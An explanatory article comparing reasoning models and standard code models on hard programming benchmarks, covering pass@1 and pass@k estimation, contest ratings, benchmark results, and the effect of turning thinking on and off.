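# Reasoning models and standard code models on hard programming benchmarks: the pass@1 gap and how it is measured

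## What are reasoning models, standard code models and pass@1?

Language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and researchers now routinely test them on writing code. A standard model answers a programming problem directly or after a short explanation, and a standard code model is a standard model that its developers have tuned for programming. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought, often thousands of words, before it gives its program. Reasoning models usually solve more competition programming problems on the first try. Researchers usually measure this with pass@1, the expected share of problems that a model solves with one sampled program per problem. Nearly all leading models now reason, so most comparisons today are between the same model with its thinking on and off, or before and after some stage of training.

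### A competition problem

In the usual programming contest, competitors get five to ten problems and about three hours. They send their programs to a server, which runs each one on hidden tests and returns little more than pass or fail (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). Most of the problems in this literature come from Codeforces, a website that holds contests every week.

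Li and colleagues reprint in full a Codeforces problem called "Backspace". The input gives two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. Someone types s from left to right and may press Backspace in place of any letter, which deletes the last letter still on the screen or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program must print YES if the typist can end up with t, and NO otherwise. One input may contain up to 100,000 such pairs, with at most 200,000 characters in all, and the program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. The public tests are four pairs shown in the problem statement with their answers: "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb", "aaa" cannot become "aaaa", and "aababa" can become "ababa". The hidden tests have the same form but also cover edge cases and running speed, and a submission counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

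The limits make the problem harder than it looks, because trying every way of replacing letters with Backspace would take too long. A string of 40 letters already allows more than a trillion ways. A good solution reads both strings once, from the end. If the last letters match, it steps back one letter in each. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace in place of that letter of s, which also deleted the letter before it, so the program skips two letters of s and compares again. Codeforces rates the problem 1500, so a contestant with that rating has an even chance of solving it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) puts all problems rated up to 2000 in its easy tier.

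### How the two kinds of model answer it

Both kinds of model begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that is the starting point for much of the open research on reasoning, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The early code models were also trained on large amounts of code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made OpenAI's Codex by training GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, the code-hosting site. Li and colleagues pre-trained AlphaCode on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code, then trained it on competition problems paired with human solutions. Later developers added instruction tuning, which means training on prompts paired with good answers, and usually a round of reinforcement learning in which a model of human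 preferences supplies the reward. Many standard models have therefore had some reinforcement learning, and its use alone does not distinguish them from reasoning models.

A standard model given the "Backspace" problem starts writing the program almost immediately. If its first lines commit it to trying every combination of key presses, it has little chance to change its approach.

Reasoning models are trained with a different use of reinforcement learning, in which the rewards are verifiable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines this method using a verifier, a fixed procedure that takes the prompt and the model's output and returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is not. Training adjusts the model to maximise the expected reward over prompts and the outputs it samples for them. For code, the verifier is a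 test suite, so the training target is pass@1 on the training problems, and the method should at least raise pass@1 on similar problems. Researchers disagree about whether training gives the model anything beyond that, and the disagreement is about pass@k at large k.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each training question. Programs earned reward for passing predefined tests, and every answer earned some reward for putting its reasoning between markers, separate from the final answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization, their training algorithm, subtracts the mean reward of the 16 answers from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes the above-average answers more probable and the others less so. The model learns nothing from a question on which all 16 answers earn the same reward. The first version, R1-Zero, was not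 shown how to reason, but its answers grew longer during training and came to include checks and changes of approach. At NVIDIA, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, removed from their code training data every problem that another strong model had solved in eight out of eight attempts, which left only about 3,500 problems.

R1 was trained in more stages than R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training on selected answers. They also used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from answers or reasoning traces written by a stronger one. A distilled model can therefore reason at length without undergoing reinforcement learning.

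On "Backspace", a reasoning model might consider the brute-force method, work out that it is far too slow, try reading from the left, find that this fails on a public test, and arrive at reading from the right. Some models can also run code while they reason. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows OpenAI's o3 writing a slow but safe solution and comparing its output with the fast solution's on small random inputs. R1 could not run code while reasoning.

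Outputs are much longer with reasoning. Zheng and colleagues measured an average of 1,020 tokens per problem for DeepSeek-V3 and 16,716 for R1, which was built from the same pre-trained model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 3,554 tokens with thinking off and 19,075 with thinking at its maximum. Developers implement such switches in various ways. Yang and colleagues, for example, turn thinking off by starting the model's answer with an empty reasoning block, so that the model goes straight to the solution.

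The term "base model" has different meanings in this literature. Guo and colleagues use it for DeepSeek-V3-Base, a raw pre-trained model, and Jain, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench*, likewise use "base" for models without instruction tuning. Yue and colleagues use it for whatever model the reinforcement learning began from. In their mathematics experiments that is also a raw pre-trained model, but in their code experiments it is either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned, or DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is already a distilled reasoning model. A reader who takes "base" to mean "standard" will misread the comparison that starts from the distilled model. "Starting model" is the safer term for a model before a given training stage.

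### pass@1 and pass@k

Before 2021, researchers mostly graded generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. Chen and colleagues showed that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. They ran the programs against tests instead and adopted a metric called pass@k, which Kulal and colleagues had used in 2019. The model writes k programs for a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one of them passes all the tests. Pass@1 is therefore the chance that a single program passes all the tests. The score depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, the test set released with it, with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

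Let p be the chance that one sampled program solves a given problem. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, however. One could draw k programs and see whether any works, but the result is a bare yes or no and varies a lot from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number n (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and compute

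pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. They then average this over all problems.

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs, picked from the n, that contain only failures. With n = 10 and c = 3, there are seven failures. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5 there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups, of which C(7, 5) = 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. When there are fewer than k failures, every group contains at least one correct program, so the estimate is exactly 1.

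The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the true value. Any group of k programs is a set of k independent samples, so it fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, and the expected fraction of groups that fail entirely is the same. Chen and colleagues show this algebraically. Since c follows a binomial distribution, the expected value of the fraction is the sum, over every possible count i, of C(n − i, k)/C(n, k) × C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, i). Factoring (1 − p)^k out of the sum leaves the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, which add up to 1.

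Estimating pass@k by putting the observed success rate c/n in place of p, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, can underestimate it on average. In the example above, this method gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832, while the unbiased formula gives 0.917. A smaller case shows that the first method is the one at fault. Suppose p is 0.5, n is 2 and k is 2, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. The two samples contain zero, one or two correct programs with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The first method gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625. The unbiased formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75.

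This happens because (1 − x)^k curves upwards, so errors in the estimate of x raise the estimated chance of failure on average, even when the errors themselves cancel out. Put another way, the shortcut draws its k programs from the pool with replacement, so it may count the same failure twice. Chen and colleagues found that a small shortfall remained even when n was more than five times k. The shortfall shrinks as n grows, so drawing more samples makes a laboratory's model look better.

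For k = 1 the problem disappears, because both formulas reduce to c/n, but the estimate is still noisy. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), most developers of code models report pass@1 but use very different numbers of samples per problem (n). The StarCoder team, for example, drew 200 from open models and 20 from models behind a paid API. On a set of 167 problems, sampling alone gives a standard error of up to 3.9 percentage points with one sample per problem and at most 1.4 with eight. Gaps of two or three points between models therefore mean little unless n is known.

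A benchmark's overall pass@1 does not determine its pass@k. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@5 of 50%. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@5 is 97%.

### Scores that resemble pass@1

The measure closest to pass@1 is the score from greedy decoding. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and in greedy decoding it is zero, so the model always takes the most probable token and writes the same program every time. A greedy score is therefore 0 or 1 for each problem, and a model whose samples succeed three times in ten may get either result. Temperature also affects sampled scores. Chen and colleagues found that for one of their smaller models 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since variety helps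 only when there are many tries. Jain and colleagues report pass@1 from ten programs per problem at 0.2, while Yang and colleagues report it from eight at 1.0.

The eight-sample figure is also called "avg@8", which is easy to confuse with pass@8. Avg@8 is the average success rate over eight generations, which is pass@1 with n = 8. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair, Yang and colleagues report an avg@4 of 41.9% and a pass@4 of 55.2% for one of their models.

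Li and colleagues introduced the notation n@k, which describes contests more faithfully than pass@k. The system samples k programs but may submit only n of them, chosen without seeing the hidden tests. In this notation pass@k is k@k, the upper limit on n@k that perfect selection would reach.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for school pupils, awards partial credit. Each of its six problems is worth 100 points, which the organisers divide among subtasks with easier and harder constraints, and a contestant keeps the best result on each subtask. Yang and colleagues' model scored 439.28 out of 600 on the 2025 problems, enough for a gold medal. That score isn't comparable to a pass@1, because the model got full marks on only two of the six problems and had up to 2,000 generations per subtask. The average share of tests passed is a milder form of partial credit.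 On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style tasks, the OpenAI team reports a pass@1 of 63.92% and an average test score of 75.80% for its model o1.

Contest ratings are even further from pass@1. Codeforces rates its users much as chess federations do, so that a player rated A finishes ahead of one rated B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). To rate a model, the OpenAI team simulated past contests and gave the model ten submissions per problem. For each solved problem, the team credited it with the median score of the humans who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts. The model's rating is the one that makes its ranks most likely. On problem 1919 E, for example, only 6 of o3's 1,162 sampled programs were correct, about half a percent, but o3 ranked its own samples before submitting, and the problem counted as solved because a correct program was among the ten it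 submitted.

Such ratings are not easy to compare between papers either. Zheng and colleagues rate OpenAI's o4-mini at 2116, while Yang and colleagues, who use different contests and allow eight submissions instead of ten, rate it at 2266. Within a single paper, ratings and pass@1 can change at very different rates. Over the last stage of R1's training, its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 64.6% to 65.9%, while its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029.

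### The benchmarks

Six sets of problems recur in the comparisons.

| Benchmark | Contents | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions, written by hand, with 7.7 tests each on average | pass@1, pass@k |
| CodeContests | 13,328 contest problems for training, 117 for validation and 165 for testing | 10 submissions out of k samples |
| LiveCodeBench | 612 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, May 2023 to August 2024; later versions add newer ones | pass@1 |
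| LiveCodeBench Pro | 584 problems from Codeforces, ICPC and IOI contests up to April 2025, with newer sets since | pass@1 by difficulty tier; rating |
| IOI | Six problems a year | Points out of 600, with up to 50 submissions per problem |
| ICPC World Finals | Problems for university teams, 12 of them in 2025 | Number of problems solved |

Unlike the other benchmarks, HumanEval has tasks closer to simple interview questions than to contest problems, and strong models have little left to gain on it. It also has weak tests. Li and colleagues took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved, read one accepted program for each, and found that 30% were wrong. For CodeContests they generated about 200 extra tests per problem, which reduced the share of wrong programs to 4%. Even so, 46% of the accepted programs they examined there were either wrong or too slow for the original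 limits. Pass@1 counts a program as correct if it passes the available tests, so the score can include programs like these.

The two LiveCodeBench sets attach a release date to each problem to guard against models having seen the answers in training. They define "hard" differently, so a model's score on "hard" problems depends heavily on which set is used. Jain and colleagues left out problems above a certain rating and took few from Codeforces, because the models of the time scored too close to zero on them for the results to distinguish one model from another. They also dropped problems that accept more than one right answer, which simple comparison of outputs cannot grade. Zheng and colleagues excluded LeetCode as too easy and too likely to have leaked, and reserved their hard tier for problems rated above 3000, which more than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve. Their medium tier, from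 2000 to 3000, would already be beyond most human competitors.

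## How much higher do reasoning models score on hard problems?

In the main comparisons, the best reasoning model solves between 1.7 and 3.4 times as many contest problems on the first try as the best standard model. The multiple depends on the difficulty of the problems, the programming language, and the models compared. The gap looks larger when measured by contest ratings than by pass@1.

### Ratings in simulated contests

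*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, February 2025) compared three of OpenAI's own models by their simulated Codeforces ratings. The standard model GPT-4o earned 808, in the 11th percentile of human competitors. The early reasoning model o1-preview earned 1258 (62nd percentile), and o1, which had more training, earned 1673 (89th percentile). Under the Elo formula in the previous section, o1's 865-point lead means that it would place ahead of GPT-4o in more than 99% of contests.

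The team used 12 contests for the site's strongest division, held between December 2023 and August 2024, after the training data ended. It left out one contest because an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, was inconvenient to grade. It weighted the contests so that those with many participants did not dominate. A model can work on every problem at once, which no human can do. The team reduced this advantage by giving the model the median human score for each problem it solved, and believed that o3's real speed would have earned it a higher rating.

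The rating is based on ten submissions per problem, so it is very different from pass@1. If half of one model's programs solve a problem and a tenth of another's do, their pass@1 scores differ by a factor of five, but with ten independent submissions their chances of solving it are 99.9% and 65%. The rating also depends on each problem's point value and on who else entered the contest. OpenAI lists success counts for each problem only for its later model o3, so readers cannot convert the ratings of 808 and 1673 into pass@1 scores.

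Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, report both measures for the same models. They rated 33 models on 54 Codeforces contests from May to November 2024 and submitted every program to Codeforces itself, so that the site's own hidden tests decided the result. Each model had eight attempts per problem. The team skipped contests for the top division alone, because most models struggled with even the simplest problems in them. For each contest it ranked the model against the human participants and solved this equation for the rating r:

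m = Σ 1/(1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400)),

where m is the model's rank and r_i is the rating of participant i. Each term is the chance that participant i finishes ahead of a contestant rated r. The solution is therefore the rating at which the expected number of people ahead matches the model's rank. A model's overall rating is its average over the contests.

The reasoning models o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview earned ratings of 1578 and 1261, while the best standard models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4o, earned 710 and 668. o1-mini's 868-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is almost the same as the one OpenAI reported, although the contests, models and rules were different. The four models' pass@1 scores were 26.9%, 18.6%, 11.8% and 9.3% respectively, so that lead corresponds here to solving a little over twice as many problems on the first try.

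A model can finish a contest in the same place as a person with the same rating but be much less reliable on any single attempt. If a problem behaves like an opponent with the same rating, a person rated 1578 has at least an 80% chance of solving any problem rated below 1300. In CodeElo, o1-mini was rated 1578 but passed only 42.8% of the time on problems rated from 1000 to 1299. It earned that rating because it had eight attempts and because Quan and colleagues assumed that a model submits within the first minute and so loses no points for time.

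Ratings are also noisy. For most models in CodeElo, the rating had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points across contests, since solving one more problem can change a weak model's rating a lot. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points. If ratings vary as much across OpenAI's 12 contests, their uncertainty is roughly 90 to 145 points, which is small compared with a gap of 865 but large enough to hide a gap of 100.

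### First-try scores

Three other papers tested many models of both kinds on contest problems. *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 456 problems from school olympiads and university contests held between January 2024 and May 2025, and ran each model four times per problem. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) converted the LiveCodeBench problems so that a model can answer in any of 12 programming languages, and ran 24 publicly available models ten times each on problems from February to May 2025. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 403 problems from 14 informatics olympiads. It kept the best of eight programs per problem, so its pass rates are pass@8, not pass@1.

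| Benchmark | Measure | Best reasoning model | Best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeElo | pass@1 | o1-mini, 26.9% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11.8% |
| AetherCode | pass@1 | o4-mini (high), 35.5% | GPT-4.1, 10.5% |
| Multi-LCB, Python only | pass@1 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 74.0% | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, 43.8% |
| LiveOIBench | pass@8 | GPT-5, 63.0% | GPT-4.1, 18.3% |

The scores of reasoning and standard models barely overlap on AetherCode. Of the twelve reasoning models tested, only the smallest, Qwen3-8B, scored below any standard model, with 10.0% against GPT-4.1's 10.5%. DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) scored 22.3% and DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) scored 8.5%. This is one of the most closely matched comparisons available because the two share a pre-trained model.

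Wang and colleagues conclude that standard models fall short of reasoning models even with four tries, which holds for most pairs of models in their data but not all. GPT-4.1 solved 15.3% of the problems in four tries, just under the 16.3% that Qwen3-32B solved in one, but more than the 12.4% that Claude 4 Opus solved in one try with thinking on.

Tuning a standard model for programming has helped little on contest problems. On AetherCode, the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder scored 7.7%, below the general-purpose standard models GPT-4.1, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. On the Python problems of Multi-LCB, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 36.6% and the general-purpose Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 38.9%, while the thinking version of the same size scored 64.0%. On CodeElo, code tuning raised the pass@1 of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model only from 5.5% to 6.0%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the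 same size from the same developer, scored 18.6%.

The lead of some reasoning models depends on the programming language. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 64.4% in Python, 44.2% in C++ and 2.8% in Rust. It averaged 22.7% over 12 languages, less than the 25.0% averaged by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older standard code model that scored only 27.5% in Python. Ivanova and colleagues attribute such drops to a lack of training in other languages. The strongest reasoning models kept their lead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 64.0%, compared with 37.5% for its Instruct counterpart. A test in Python alone can therefore overstate how much better a reasoning model is at solving problems.

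Reasoning models do not always score higher than standard ones. In LiveOIBench, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1's outputs solved 16.9% of the problems and had a rating of 1284, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 17.1% and had a rating of 1283. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled the same way ranked at about the third percentile of human contestants. Still, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were the only standard models that solved more than 10% of the problems, even with eight tries.

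The gap is narrower on tasks closer to ordinary software work. The HackerRank Astra tasks involve several files and common web frameworks. OpenAI reports that o1 had a pass@1 of 63.9% on them, 3.03% above o1-preview, which was 9.98% above GPT-4o. If these are percentage points, o1-preview scored about 60.9% and GPT-4o about 50.9%, so o1 solved roughly a quarter more tasks than GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reports a gain of 8.1% from GPT-4o to o1-preview and a further 8.6% from o1-preview to o1. The models had five tries per task, so these scores are not pass@1.

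### How the gap changes with difficulty

The gap in percentage points is largest on problems of intermediate difficulty and small on very easy or very hard ones. The Elo formula gives a rough picture of why, using OpenAI's ratings for o1 and GPT-4o and treating each problem as an opponent with its own rating. On a very easy problem rated 0, far below anything on Codeforces, both models would succeed at least 99% of the time. On a problem rated 1240, halfway between the two models' ratings, o1 would succeed 92% of the time and GPT-4o 8%. On a problem rated 2000, the chances would be 13% and 0.1%, and on one rated 3000, both would almost always fail.

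On easier benchmarks, Wang and colleagues note that the strongest models pass more than 90% of HumanEval and of MBPP, a set of 974 basic Python exercises. No other model can lead them by more than ten points. We can only infer from this ceiling that the gap between reasoning and standard models is small on such tasks, because none of these benchmark papers compares the two on HumanEval.

The contest benchmarks cover the middle and the hard end. This table uses one pair of models from each of two benchmarks.

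| Problems | Reasoning model | Standard model | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CodeElo** | **o1-mini** | **ChatGPT-4o** | | |
| Easy (rated 800 to 999) | 74.5% | 36.5% | 38.0 | 2.0 |
| Medium (1000 to 1299) | 42.8% | 14.0% | 28.8 | 3.1 |
| Hard (1300 and above) | 11.7% | 0.8% | 10.9 | 14 |
| **AetherCode** | **DeepSeek-R1** | **DeepSeek-V3** | | |
| Easy | 46.2% | 20.8% | 25.4 | 2.2 |
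| Medium | 16.0% | 4.0% | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Hard | 3.8% | 0% | 3.8 | n/a |
| Extreme | 0% | 0% | 0 | n/a |

As problems get harder, the lead of reasoning models shrinks in percentage points but grows as a ratio, so the claim that their advantage "increases with difficulty" is true only of the ratio. Both measures become unreliable at the hardest level because they depend on a handful of successes. AetherCode's extreme tier consists of problems that no human solved during the contest. According to the first version of *AetherCode* (2025), it contains 20 problems, so each model made 80 attempts. The 3.8% that o4-mini scored on this tier amounts to three correct programs.

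The same tier name can mean different levels of difficulty in different benchmarks. The "Backspace" problem from the previous section has a Codeforces rating of 1500, so it would count as hard in CodeElo and easy in LiveCodeBench Pro. AetherCode's easy problems, which come from elite competitions, are harder for the models than CodeElo's easy ones. The original R1 scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, but a newer version of R1 solved fewer than half of AetherCode's easy problems.

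Human ratings also predict difficulty for models only loosely. In OpenAI's results for o3, 1,059 of 1,162 sampled programs solved a problem rated 2700, but only 9 of 1,162 solved one rated 1700. The Elo formula's smooth curve describes averages, and individual problems can lie far from it.

### How the gap changes with the type of problem

Codeforces labels each problem with the techniques that solve it, and the gap varies widely between labels. In CodeElo, o1-mini's pass@1 was twice that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.9% and 16.0%) on "implementation" problems, which mainly require carrying out the described steps correctly. It was about seven times as high on combinatorics, which involves counting arrangements (25.0% and 3.6%), and six times as high on data structures (14.8% and 2.5%). On tree problems, o1-mini solved 4.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved none.

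The two DeepSeek models show a similar pattern on AetherCode. R1 scored 23.1% on string problems and V3 scored 14.4%, compared with 19.3% and 3.9% on mathematics and 14.6% and 1.8% on dynamic programming. In dynamic programming, a program builds its answer from stored answers to smaller subproblems, and the hard step is finding the right subproblems before writing any code. A long chain of thought plausibly helps most with this kind of step, but the benchmark scores do not test that explanation directly.

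The labels also partly reflect difficulty. Wang and colleagues warn that some of their categories may contain harder problems. Several categories are also small, with 26 problems on strings and 24 on trees. In LiveOIBench, V3 scores higher than R1 on two labels, trees (8.7% against 4.2%) and segment trees, a data structure for answering questions about ranges of a list (8.1% against 7.7%). These percentages are so small that a few more problems could easily change them.

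The two kinds of model also fail in different ways. Zou and colleagues sorted six models' submissions by outcome and found that the stronger reasoning models wrote far fewer programs that failed to compile or ran out of time or memory, but crashes during execution fell by less. They suggest that strong models write more heavily optimised code, which is more likely to crash on unusual inputs. On AetherCode, wrong answers made up about 70% to 80% of most models' failures. About half of the Claude models' failures were instead due to time limits, because on difficult problems they tended to choose methods that were correct but too slow.

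### Where things stand in late 2026

The newest comparison no longer includes a standard model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) tests ten reasoning models on three sets of problems, using its own test software. It averages the IOI and ICPC results over 1,000 runs and the LiveCodeBench Pro results over eight. The IOI column gives the points from one sample per problem as a share of the 600 available, so it includes partial credit. The other two columns give pass@1.

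| Model | LiveCodeBench Pro | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 17.6% | 21.7% | 16.9% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 45.6% | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 58.4% | 40.8% | 32.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.4% | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.5% | 55.3% | 65.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | 71.6% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 72.6% | 45.5% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 74.5% | 50.7% | 57.4% |
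| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.2% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.8% | 66.0% | 65.7% |

Reasoning models score between 17.6% and 83.8% on LiveCodeBench Pro. This 66-point range is wider than any gap between reasoning models and standard code models in the earlier comparisons. Knowing that a model is a reasoning model therefore does little to predict how well it will do on hard problems.

Two rows show how much training can change a model that already reasons. Ficek and colleagues made Nemotron-3-Nano-CC by training Nemotron-3-Nano further for programming contests. Distillation on 1.2 million reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised its LiveCodeBench Pro score from 17.6% to 70.7%, and reinforcement learning then added 0.9 points. Its final score of 71.6% was slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 69.5%, but it scored lower than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on IOI and ICPC problems.

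The ranking also depends on the contest. GLM-5.2 leads on two of the three sets and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the third. Qwen3.6-35B scores well above Nemotron-Cascade-2 on LiveCodeBench Pro and well below it on ICPC problems. The ICPC set has only 12 problems, so each is worth more than eight percentage points. A thousand runs reduce the sampling noise, but the scores still depend on which 12 problems the organisers chose.

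The table also leaves out the proprietary models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the best first-try scores in late 2026 are probably higher than these. No model in the table earned more than about two-thirds of the available IOI points with one sample per problem. In an unofficial run under the contestants' limits on time and submissions, a contest-specific version of Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems, using repeated submissions and feedback from the judge. The best human contestant scored 498.27.

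### Why these comparisons do not isolate reasoning

Almost every pair of models above differs in several ways besides reasoning, so the gaps between their scores don't measure the effect of reasoning alone.

The reasoning models are usually smaller than the standard models they are compared with, so size probably does not explain the gap. Qwen3-32B scored more than twice as high on AetherCode as Qwen3-Coder, which has fifteen times as many parameters. Among models of the same kind, though, larger ones do score higher. On AetherCode, Qwen3-8B scored 10.0%, Qwen3-32B 16.3% and Qwen3-235B 17.6%. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is harder to interpret because OpenAI's paper gives neither their sizes nor their training data.

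Training data and release dates differ as well. Developers usually release a reasoning model after the standard model it competes with, and the additional training often includes many more programming problems. OpenAI describes o1's training as reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but o1 also learned to write and run code in a secure environment, so it can compile a program, test it on the public examples and correct it within a single sample. If o1 had this tool during the contests, part of its lead over GPT-4o came from running code. The DeepSeek pair avoids some of these problems because both models share a starting point. R1 still had extra training on reasoning tasks, so the gap between the two reflects both that training and the longer answers.

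In LiveOIBench, most standard models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens per problem, while the reasoning models typically wrote tens of thousands. Changing only the output budget can substantially change a reasoning model's score. In Multi-LCB, gpt-oss-120b scored 56.0% on Python problems at its low reasoning setting and 71.1% at medium. A benchmark that runs each model at one setting therefore shows only one of the scores that model could get. Output limits can also lower reasoning models' scores. AetherCode stopped every model at 32,768 tokens, which did not affect the standard models but may have cut off some reasoning models before they reached an answer.

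Standard models sometimes reason before they answer. Quan and colleagues gave every model in CodeElo the same prompt, which invited it to outline its thought process before writing the program. They therefore compared models that reason briefly with models trained to reason at length.

One comparison in LiveOIBench uses the same model, Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off. Zou and colleagues drew eight programs per problem in each mode. The model solved 27.7% of the problems with thinking on and 8.8% with it off, and its ratings were 1665 and 1040, respectively.

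## How much does thinking add when the model stays the same?

Thinking roughly tripled the share of LiveOIBench problems that Qwen3-32B solved. This result isolates the effect of thinking better than comparisons between different models do, because it uses the same weights with thinking on and off, so neither size nor pre-training can explain the difference. On contest problems, strong models tested this way gain 23 to 37 points of pass@1 from thinking. On simple tasks most of the gain disappears, and some small models do better with thinking off, because with it on they often reach the output limit before they write a program.

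Testers switch thinking off by inserting the markers that open and close a reasoning trace with nothing between them, and the model continues as if it had finished thinking. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3's developers trained their models for this by fine-tuning the largest ones on a mixture of answers with and without traces, and the smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones. Models that have seen only full traces in training may react less predictably to an empty one. Even with an empty trace, a model can still reason in its visible answer.

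### Seven open models, on and off

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, ran this test on seven open-weight models. Three are Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other four have 7 or 8 billion: Llama-R1-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1; OLMo3-7B, from Ai2; and two NVIDIA models, OpenReason-7B for general reasoning and CodeReason-7B for code. Each model had 32,000 output tokens per task for the trace and the program combined. The team used greedy decoding, so each model wrote one program per task in each mode.

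| Benchmark setting | Tasks | What the model must do | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 542 | Write short Python functions (HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests) | No consistent effect |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | Write practical Python that calls libraries | No consistent effect |
| LiveCodeBench | 342 | Solve recent contest problems | +25 points for Qwen3-32B; little or negative for several others |
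| CodeContests | 165 | Solve contest problems | +30 points for Qwen3-32B; slight for CodeReason-7B |
| CRUXEval, input | 800 | Find an input that gives a stated output | Large gain for Qwen3; often a loss for the NVIDIA models |
| CRUXEval, output | 800 | Predict what a short function returns | Large gain for Qwen3; often a loss for the NVIDIA models |

CodeContests has 165 tasks, so the standard error of a score is up to 3.9 points. Qwen3-32B's 30-point gain is much larger than that, but CodeReason-7B's slight gain may be noise. OLMo3-7B scored as high or higher with thinking off on several benchmarks. Llama-R1-8B was weak on contest problems with thinking on or off.

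The three Qwen models gained 34 points on average across the two CRUXEval settings. The answer in both is a single short value, so planning a longer program cannot explain the gain. More likely, the models used the trace to work through the function line by line.

### Thinking until the budget runs out

Much of the variation between models comes from one kind of failure, which Twist and colleagues call reasoning-trace overflow. Let B be the output budget, and split the output y into a trace y_r and an answer y_a. Overflow occurs when

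|y| = B, |y_r| = B and |y_a| = 0,

that is, when the model reaches the limit while still inside its trace. The team did not search unfinished traces for usable code, so every overflow counts as a failed task. The overflow rate therefore caps the score: a model that overflows on half the tasks cannot have a pass@1 above 50%, however good its finished programs are.

Overflow was rare on EvalPlus for most models, although OpenReason-7B overflowed there on 27.7% of tasks. It was much more common on LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, and for several pairs of model and benchmark more than half of the outputs overflowed. BigCodeBench, which also asks for full programs, had lower rates than the contest sets, so program length is probably not the main cause. The CRUXEval results support this, since Llama-R1-8B and both NVIDIA models often overflowed on its input-finding task, which requires only a short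 answer. Among the Qwen models, the rate fell sharply as size increased. Qwen3-8B overflowed on 21.4% of tasks on average across the six settings, while Qwen3-32B almost never overflowed on the four non-contest settings.

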